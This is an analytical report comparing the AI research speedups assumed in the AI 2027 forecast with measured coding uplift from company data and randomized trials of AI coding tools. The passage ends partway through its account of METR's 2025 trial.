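# Measured AI coding speedups and the research speedups assumed in AI 2027

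## What AI 2027 assumed and what a progress multiplier measures

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, told as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that are good at AI research and then uses them to build better ones. During 2027 it goes from automating its programming to having systems that outdo the best people at every cognitive task. The pace depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up the company's research. *AI 2027* assumes that research goes 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, two to three times as fast by January 2027, and four or five times as fast once AI does all the coding.

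The early dates in AI 2027 have now passed or are close. Meanwhile, researchers have run randomized trials of AI coding tools, and AI companies have surveyed their staff and counted the code that AI writes for them. Almost none of this work measures the research speedup in the forecast. The term "AI speedup" can refer to faster coding or faster research, and a programmer can finish a task in half the time while her laboratory makes discoveries only slightly faster.

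In a note of November 2025, the authors explained that the year in the title was their modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had said the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the stretch in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Falling behind the story's calendar therefore would not by itself refute what the authors believed. The multipliers are a separate claim about how much an AI of a given ability helps, which could be right even if the AI arrives late.

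### The definition

In the story's entry for early 2026, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 internally and makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning a given amount of computing power ("compute") into AI capability. It includes both small efficiency gains and whole new approaches, such as the field's move from game-playing systems to large language models. AI 2027 calls this speedup a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that one week of research with AI achieves as much as 1.5 weeks without it.

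A companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines the multiplier exactly by comparing the leading AI project under two hypothetical conditions. With AI, the project carries on as normal. Without AI, its staff may not use AI to speed up algorithmic progress. The project may not scale up its compute significantly under either condition (the paper suggests a ceiling of about 1%). The multiplier is the number N for which N weeks without AI produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it.

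Several consequences follow from this wording.

The progress multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run. If an experiment ties up the chips for three days, an AI that writes its code in ten minutes doesn't shorten those three days. This is the main reason a large speedup in programming can go with a modest multiplier.

In the condition without AI, researchers can still use models in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role", for instance to generate synthetic training data, or as the subjects of experiments, because researchers at these companies do that anyway. They cannot use AI to choose experiments or to write the code for them.

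The comparison also assumes that the project without AI has as many researchers as OpenBrain would have hired on past trends. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this rather awkward rule because, if the comparison used a company's actual staff, the company could raise its multiplier without improving its AI, by firing people whom AI had made redundant.

Finally, the multiplier measures the speed of research relative to human researchers working alone. Suppose that human researchers alone would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the discoveries ran out, which in the authors' example happens after five to ten halvings. Research could also get harder as AI makes researchers faster, so an outsider who looked only at the pace of new models could see no acceleration even with a multiplier well above 1.

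No leading laboratory works without AI, so nobody can observe the project without it. Any figure for a real company's multiplier is therefore a judgement or a calculation from something else people can measure.

### From algorithmic progress to all progress

The multiplier leaves out the growth of compute, which in the authors' view accounts for about half of AI progress. In the story AI does nothing to hasten that half. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore means much less than a 50% acceleration of AI as a whole. Over twelve months OpenBrain gets eighteen months' worth of algorithmic progress and twelve months' worth of compute growth. If each counts for half, the total is fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress in a year:

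(1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25

For the larger multipliers, *AI 2027* uses a rougher rule and halves them. A footnote equates a fourfold rate of algorithmic progress with a roughly twofold rate overall, and in the scenario's June 2027 a multiplier of 10 becomes an overall speedup of about 5. Averaging each multiplier with 1 gives 2.5 and 5.5 instead. Halving is a tolerable shortcut for large multipliers, but it fails for the smaller ones that can be checked today, because half of 1.5 is 0.75, which would mean that AI slowed progress.

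The table below lists the story's multipliers with the averaged figure beside each. The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that algorithms account for half of progress. If they accounted for a third, the 1.25x in the top row would be 1.17x.

| Date in the story | AI system | Progress multiplier | Speedup of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
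| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2x | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 2.5x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in a largely automated company | 10x | 5.5x |

Agent-2, the system with a multiplier of 3, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. It only matches a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile in "research taste", the skill of deciding what to study and which experiments to run. AI 2027 describes the result as every researcher becoming the manager of a team of AIs.

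### The superhuman coder

Agent-3 reaches the milestone that AI 2027 calls the superhuman coder. To meet the definition in *Takeoff Forecast*, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. Each agent must on average complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and together the agents must cover the specialities of the other top coders. The speed refers to finished tasks, so an AI that typed 30 times as fast but needed many attempts would not qualify. Coding here includes implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth the compute.

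Thirty times as many workers, each thirty times as fast, would do 900 times as much coding as the company's researchers would if they all matched its best coder and did nothing else. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that this would produce a progress multiplier of 5. In their view, then, a coding speedup is a poor guide to the research speedup unless we also know what else the research needs.

The story gives the superhuman coder a progress multiplier of 4, while *Takeoff Forecast* gives it 5. The story's footnote calls the 4 an "uncertain best guess" and refers readers to *Takeoff Forecast* for the reasoning. The difference matters little. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 5 by combining guesses about the separate ways abundant coding labour would help, and they stress that the result "is just a guess" and that the true value could be substantially higher or lower. Beyond the superhuman coder,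 they forecast multipliers of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent one and 2,000 for a system vastly better than people at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part could largely extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. The 1.5 figure falls within that period.

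### Other things that go by the name of speedup

The simplest measurement is how long a task takes. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gives a speed factor. Studies often report a percentage change in time instead, which is easy to convert incorrectly. A developer who takes 19% longer with AI has a speed factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. One who takes 18% less time has a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22x. A speed factor of 1.5x requires a third less time, and a factor of 5x requires 80% less. "20% faster" is ambiguous because it can mean taking 20% less time, which is 1.25x, or getting 20% more done in an hour, which is 1.2x.

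Coding uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's coding output per hour. It differs from the growth in the amount of code, because people also change how many hours they spend coding. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much the two can differ. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. The uplift is about 4.2x if they now spend almost all their time coding, and about 23x if coding has shrunk to 17% of their time.

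Researcher uplift covers the whole job, including reading, planning, writing, coding and arguing about results, with compute held fixed. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 2x means that AI is as useful as doubling the speed at which every researcher does everything, while a parallel uplift of 2x means that it is as useful as doubling the number of researchers. Serial uplift is usually worth more, since extra people get in each other's way and some steps have to wait for others. In their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making every researcher 30 times as fast would multiply algorithmic progress by 7, and that then adding 30 times as many researchers would multiply it by only a further 3.

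The last measure, the R&D speedup, is the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's overall progress, given that progress also needs compute. Kwa works through the whole series of measures in one example, starting from an eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Assuming that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else, he gets a serial researcher uplift of 2.83x. He then applies a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how labour and compute combine, and gets an R&D speedup of 1.77x. All three figures can describe the same company in the same quarter. The 8x is not comparable to the scenario's 1.5x, because it counts lines of code rather than discoveries. Kwa offers the calculation as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagree with him, partly over how much one can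 conclude from line counts.

Even the 1.77x has no exact counterpart in *AI 2027*. If it refers to all AI progress, the scenario's matching figure for early 2026 is 1.25x, and if it refers to algorithmic research alone, the matching figure is 1.5x. Kwa compares his figure with a threshold that Anthropic set for the overall pace of its AI progress, which suggests that 1.25x is the better match. But the rule of thumb behind his figure and the averaging behind the 1.25x treat compute differently, so the two can't be compared precisely.

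### Speed and value

All of these measures run into a further difficulty, which is that people do different work once they have AI. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, separates the uplift on "old tasks", the ones that filled a typical day before AI (in 2021, say), from the uplift on "new tasks", the ones that fill a typical day now. The uplift in value lies between them:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

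Suppose, for example, that a researcher used to spend seven hours a day on work that AI cannot speed up and one hour building dashboards. AI now lets her build dashboards ten times as fast. Her old day's work would take 7.1 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.13x. But she now builds more dashboards, spending four hours on them and four on her other work. Without AI, this new day's work would have taken 4 + 40 = 44 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 5.5x. Her true gain is at least 1.13x, because she could have kept her old routine but preferred the new one. It is at most 5.5x, and probably far less, because she did not think the extra dashboards were worth building when each took ten times as long.

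*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls these "Cadillac tasks", meaning work on which the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained. Kwa gives examples of code that his colleagues at METR would not have written by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

The gap can be large. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its technical staff had time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The analyst treats these factors as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People choose to give an agent the tasks that it does well.

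In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked respondents separately about speed, meaning the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Value is closer to what *AI 2027* is about, because finishing unneeded tasks does not advance a laboratory's research. It is also much harder to judge than speed, which respondents can time.

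### Faster than what?

Every speedup is a ratio, and the sources divide by different things.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are not quite consistent about their baseline. Their general description bars the project without AI from using any AI to speed up its algorithmic work. When they rephrase this as a question one could ask a researcher, they specify weeks with "no post-2024 AIs", which would still allow the tools of 2024. The difference is small if those tools helped little. If they already made research 1.1 times as fast, a multiplier of 1.5 over the 2024 tools would be 1.65 over no AI.

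Randomized trials compare work done with AI to work done without it. In its early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The comparison is clean because the same people work on the same projects in the same months. But it measures only how much AI helps with the kinds of tasks developers listed, and leaves out experiments and compute.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day (that is, added to the company's shared codebase) stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. The flat years provide a baseline and some reason to credit AI with most of the rise. But the 8x also includes the effects of anything else that changed how much code Anthropic's engineers merge, such as new products or a different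 mix of staff. A trial is designed to exclude such changes, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the progress multiplier also excludes them.

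## How faster coding translates into faster research

To derive their multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the company's coding goes about 100 times as fast as before. Most of the derivation is about why research would then go only 5 times as fast.

AI 2027 divides algorithmic research into choosing experiments (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and implementing them (writing, running and monitoring the code). The superhuman coder takes over writing the code, but the team still has to wait for experiments and debate the results. If coding used to take up half of a project's time, a team that otherwise worked the same way would finish about twice as fast, and an even faster coder would barely help. To get from a twofold speedup to a fivefold one, the company has to reorganise its research around code that takes little time to write.

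### The guesses behind the 5x

The largest gain, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at 1.5x to 3x, comes from what they call flexible prioritization. A company normally splits its chips among several teams because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. In their example, raising the best team's share of compute from 20% to 100% makes that team only about 1.5 times as fast today. If coding took no time, the team could launch each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and five times the compute would make it nearly five times as fast. The company could then usefully give all its compute to its most promising project for a while.

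Smaller experiments add another 1.2x to 2x. Once coding is no longer the bottleneck, saving compute directly speeds up research, so teams look for ways to test each idea with less of it. The company can also favour research that needs little compute, such as building elaborate scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Reducing waste adds a further 1.2x to 2x, because agents look for bugs before a run starts, watch it overnight and stop it once the answer is clear. More complex experiments, which test more variables at once or rule out more confounders, add 1.1x to 1.5x. The estimate also includes a factor of 0.8x to 1x because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

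Multiplying the geometric means of each range's endpoints gives 5.8x, the same figure Kokotajlo and Lifland report, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. Their interval is narrow given how uncertain the inputs are. It matches the result of treating the five guesses as independent, so that an overestimate of one tends to offset an underestimate of another. If they were too optimistic or too pessimistic about all five at once, the product could lie anywhere from 1.9x to 18x. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

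Multiplying guesses in this way may overshoot. When they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought too high. Two methods based on surveys gave 24 and 26, and they settled on 25. They also cite a March 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The five estimates of the overall speedup had a geometric mean of about 5x, but multiplying the respondents' guesses about the separate factors gave about 14x.

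The allowance for smaller experiments faces a more specific objection. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports, based on his team's research at the University of Chicago, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is right, a laboratory can't shrink its most valuable experiments very far.

However, a superhuman coder would probably help somewhat with choosing experiments, which the five factors leave out. AI 2027 weighs this against the tendency to overshoot and lowers the estimate from 5.8x to 5x. In the AI Futures Project's later model, the speedup from full coding automation is calculated from the model's other assumptions rather than set by hand.

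The breakdown only covers the case in which coding takes almost no time. The tools people used in 2025 and 2026 speed up coding by a modest factor, so we need a formula that works for any coding speedup.

### From coding uplift to researcher uplift

Here g is the coding uplift, β is the share of working time a researcher spent on coding before AI, and U is the researcher uplift. We assume for now that AI helps only with coding.

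The most cautious formula keeps the researcher's tasks fixed:

U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

She does exactly the work she did before, and only the coding part of her day gets shorter. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The dashboard builder's uplift of 1.13x on her old tasks, in the previous section, was an example of it. As g grows, U approaches 1/(1 − β), so someone who used to spend half her time coding can never do better than 2x. The formula gives a lower bound on her uplift, since she could always keep her old routine. (The time she spends checking the AI's code has to count as coding time, or g will come out too high.)

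The next formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, an economists' standard for output that depends on several inputs:

U = g^β

In this formula, a 1% rise in coding output per hour raises research output by β%. The researcher spends the same share of her time on coding as before, gets g times as much code, and finds uses for it, but the amount of thinking she does stays the same. The formula puts no limit on research output, which is hard to believe at extreme values because it implies that enough code could make up for any shortage of ideas.

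Both are special cases of a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which Kwa works out for this problem:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The elasticity, σ, describes how easily code can replace a researcher's other work. At σ = 0, code can't replace any of it, and the formula becomes the fixed-task bound. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, code and other work are complements, so each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, and a researcher whose coding speeds up shifts time to her other work, which now limits her progress. Above 1, they are substitutes, and she spends more of her time coding. The table shows the researcher uplift if coding took half her time before the speedup.

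| Coding uplift (g) | Fixed tasks (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.09x | 1.09x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.37x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 4x | 1.60x | 1.78x | 2.00x | 2.50x |
| 8x | 1.78x | 2.18x | 2.83x | 4.50x |

The choice of formula hardly affects the estimated research speedup when the coding uplift is small, but at an uplift of 8x it changes the estimate by a factor of two and a half. At that uplift, coding would fall to about a quarter of the researcher's time if σ = 0.5 and rise to almost nine tenths if σ = 2.

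Nobody has measured σ directly, so it is unclear which column is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model, assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. Kwa thinks values below 0.5 are unlikely, because Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person would then require an implausibly high coding uplift. His β of 0.5 is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, and he is unsure of it. The choice of β matters a good deal. Under Cobb-Douglas, a coding uplift of 8x gives a researcher uplift of 1.9x if coding used to take 30% of a researcher's time and 4.3x if it used to take 70%.

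A single value of g can also mislead, because AI speeds up some code much more than other code. Kwa suspects that low-stakes code gains the most. Suppose that half of a researcher's coding goes eight times as fast and the other half goes no faster. The average speedup is 4.5x, for which the fixed-task formula gives an uplift of 1.64x. But the work that used to fill her day now takes 78% as long, so her actual uplift on that work is 1.28x. Surveys that average people's speedups over separate tasks may make this mistake, while studies that measure total time avoid it.

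### Adding computing power

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one input to research. Chips are another. Estimating how much less output rises requires a rule for how labour and chips combine to produce research.

Ryan Greenblatt offers one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to claims about an Anthropic model called Mythos:

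speed of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour in this formula is the serial researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which the company increases its computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1 because doubling the speed of both the staff and the chips would double the speed of the whole laboratory. If only the staff ran twice as fast, research would go 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula for increases of less than about 30x, but he is unsure of the constants. He considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, "somewhat plausible".

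AI 2027's progress multiplier compares two projects with the same compute, so the compute term is 1 and the multiplier is U^0.55. Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithmic research, so Kwa's 1.77x estimate for Anthropic corresponds to a progress multiplier. To estimate the effect on AI progress as a whole, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. On that basis, 1.77x becomes roughly 1.5x overall, which is below the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold.

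If a superhuman coder makes coding 100 times as fast, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, Cobb-Douglas gives a researcher uplift of 10x and a multiplier of 3.5. Under the fixed-task bound, the multiplier is less than 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 would need a researcher uplift of almost 19x. They are therefore somewhat more optimistic than the standard formulas, though a coding share of about 64% would close the gap under Cobb-Douglas.

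#### Where the exponents come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland used their own method to estimate the effect of compute for the superhuman AI researcher. They observe that if people work 30 times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, each person has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work she experiences. One can therefore ask researchers how much slower they would be with less compute, a question they can at least imagine answering.

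In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they think frontier research needs more compute than safety research does. They then extrapolated to 22% of normal speed with a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 6.6, which they round to 7x. Greenblatt's formula gives 30^0.55 = 6.5x for the same case.

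The agreement depends on the adjustment, so it is less impressive than it looks. An answer of 0.4 corresponds to a compute exponent of about 0.4 and a labour exponent of about 0.6, while the poll's unadjusted 0.6 corresponds to a compute exponent of only 0.22. When the poll asked about ten times as much compute instead, the median speedup was 1.18x. In a separate Twitter poll of 185 people, the median was between 1.2x and 2x. People apparently expect a compute shortage to slow research more than a glut would speed it up. This is consistent with compute and labour being complements, and it suggests that compute would matter more as labour became abundant.

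Economists also estimate exponents from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the share of its budget spent on an input equals that input's exponent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that leading AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research budgets on compute. Their central figure is 0.67, which leaves labour with an exponent of about a third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses labour's share of research spending across the United States to arrive at 0.7 for labour. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because an AI laboratory spends far more on computing than an ordinary research department. However, it depends on a guess about company budgets and on the assumption that companies choose their mix of staff and chips well.

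Greenblatt's plausible range thus runs roughly from the value implied by AI companies' budgets to the value implied by American research budgets. His 0.55 is a judgement between them.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The exponent describes the effect of adding labour at today's mix of staff and chips. If AI multiplies labour many times over, the effect depends on whether labour and compute can substitute for each other. The same question arose within labour, for code and other work.

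Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute compute for staff, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. The more easily a company can replace staff with compute, the more it should increase its compute per employee in response, so the size of that increase can be used to estimate the elasticity of substitution. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

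Research may depend on experiments near the size of the latest models, rather than on compute as such. Those models have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. Re-estimating with near-frontier experiments in place of compute, and no other change, gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

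So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what one counts as an input. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The result would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Both also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings "inconclusive".

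In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that studies of other parts of the economy put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If the same range applied to AI research, with equal weight on labour and compute, research speed would be capped at between 2 and 100 times today's, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had. The elasticity for American manufacturing, about 0.7, would imply a cap of about 6x. Davidson finds any cap below 10x implausible and thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

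He argues in part that the economic studies measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, but not what happens when it hires smarter ones. The studies also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an AI takeoff would change it by many powers of ten. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This seems a strong reply to the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu, although the number of researchers was growing at the same time, which may have hidden some of the effect of having fewer experiments.

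Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Greenblatt and Lifland challenge this view in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, where they imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect many fast automated researchers to make much more. The thought experiment shows that labour matters at a given level of compute, but it is a poor guide to how much, because if labour and compute are complements, removing researchers slows progress more than adding them speeds it up.

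The dispute matters far more for the later multipliers in AI 2027 than for the early ones. With Greenblatt's weights, a multiplier of 1.5 requires a researcher uplift of 2.1x at an elasticity of 1, 2.2x at 0.7 and 2.5x at 0.5, and it becomes impossible only when the elasticity falls below about a third. A multiplier of 5 requires an uplift of 19x at an elasticity of 1 and about 250x at 0.7, while at 0.5 no amount of labour is enough.

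Experiments could narrow this down. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to randomly vary both labour and compute across teams, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. Failing that, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

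### What a multiplier of 1.5 requires

AI 2027's figure for early 2026 can now be worked backwards. Compute is fixed, so by Greenblatt's formula

U = 1.5^(1/0.55) = 2.09

AI would have to be worth as much as making every researcher about 2.1 times as fast at everything. If it speeds up only coding, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, then under Cobb-Douglas the coding uplift has to be 2.09² = 4.4x, which means an hour of coding would have to take less than 14 minutes. With an elasticity of 0.5 between code and other work, the required uplift rises to 6.8x. Under the fixed-task bound, no coding uplift is enough, because the researcher uplift can't exceed 2x and the multiplier can't exceed 1.46.

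That last result falls just short, and small changes to the assumptions would reverse it. The table shows how the requirement changes with the labour exponent, holding coding at half of researchers' time.

| Labour exponent | Basis | Researcher uplift needed | Coding uplift needed, Cobb-Douglas | Coding uplift needed, fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Low end of Greenblatt's range | 3.9x | 15x | Impossible |
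| 0.33 | Ho and Whitfill's spending shares | 3.4x | 11x | Impossible |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's central guess | 2.1x | 4.4x | Impossible |
| 0.60 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted poll | 2.0x | 3.9x | 57x |
| 0.70 | High end of Greenblatt's range | 1.8x | 3.2x | 8.3x |

The share of time spent on coding matters about as much. Under Cobb-Douglas with Greenblatt's central exponent, the coding uplift needed is 12x if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 2.9x if it used to take 70%. The fixed-task bound allows a multiplier of 1.5 once the share passes 52%.

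These requirements are most likely to be too strict because they assume that AI helps only with coding. Researchers also use it to read papers, analyse results and draft plans. If AI made all of that other work 1.3 times as fast, the coding uplift needed would fall from 4.4x to 3.4x under Cobb-Douglas. Under the fixed-task bound, where no coding uplift would otherwise be enough, the requirement would be 5.3x. Measuring only coding speed could therefore miss a good part of what produces the multiplier.

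The same steps can be run forwards with the central assumptions. A 2x coding uplift then gives a multiplier of 1.17 to 1.21, and a 4x uplift gives 1.30 to 1.46. The low end of each range comes from the fixed-task bound and the high end from Cobb-Douglas. A 1.2x uplift gives about 1.05 under either formula.

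## Randomized trials of AI coding tools up to mid-2025

On the central assumptions above, AI would have to raise coding output per hour about 4.4-fold to make algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast. Researchers began measuring coding uplift with randomized trials in 2022. The four trials below cover tools up to early 2025. The average uplift was far below 4.4-fold in all of them, and in the trial with the most capable tools, AI made programmers slower.

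Speedups are hard to measure because a programmer can do a task for the first time only once. If she fixes a bug with AI in an hour, nobody can observe how long the same fix would have taken her without it. A randomized trial estimates that time from other people or other tasks. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, difficulty, motivation and anything else that affects speed, including things that nobody recorded. Any remaining difference comes from AI or chance, and a confidence interval shows how much of the difference chance could explain.

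Random assignment balances only the people and tasks in the trial, so a sound result for freelancers writing a small web server may be quite wrong for engineers at an AI laboratory.

### Trials of the earlier tools

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot run in May and June 2022, just before its general release. Copilot suggested the next lines of code, or a whole function, as the programmer typed. The researchers hired 95 freelancers and asked each to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They paid more for faster work and counted the task as finished when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

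The averages cover only the participants who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without, so the groups compared are not quite the randomized ones. The task also suited AI unusually well, because it was short and self-contained, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied how Copilot affected developers' ordinary work. It analysed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 while deciding whether to adopt the tool. The companies gave a random selection of their developers access before the others, and the researchers counted pull requests, which are finished pieces of code that a developer submits for review. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week,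 with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%). The estimates for the separate companies ranged from 18% to 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and including its patchy data lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Because people who choose to use a new tool may differ from those who don't, Cui and colleagues used the random offer to estimate Copilot's effect. They also tried the more common method of tracking how output changed when people adopted Copilot. This gave increases of 53% at Accenture and 8% at Microsoft, compared with 18% and 27% in the experiment. The experimental figures are noisy, but the common method evidently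 does not err in a consistent direction, which makes its errors hard to correct.

Pull request counts are an imperfect measure because developers can raise them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that company norms keep pull request sizes fairly stable.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues returned to timing a set task but made it more realistic. In the summer of 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to ten existing files, using the company's own infrastructure. Half could use three in-house AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and turned written instructions into edits. Engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, Paradis and colleagues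 estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, though the interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

### METR's trial

These tools could do little without a person directing every edit. By early 2025, programmers could ask an agent to make a change, and it would search the project, edit several files and run the tests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's test of such tools between February and June of that year. METR told applicants to the study that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research.

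Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or saved changes, to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway.

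Each developer first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. The tasks took two hours on average.

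Each developer therefore worked under both conditions. The developers fixed their lists before the coin flip, so nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer, and twelve of the sixteen were slower with AI. The estimate comes from a regression:

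log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

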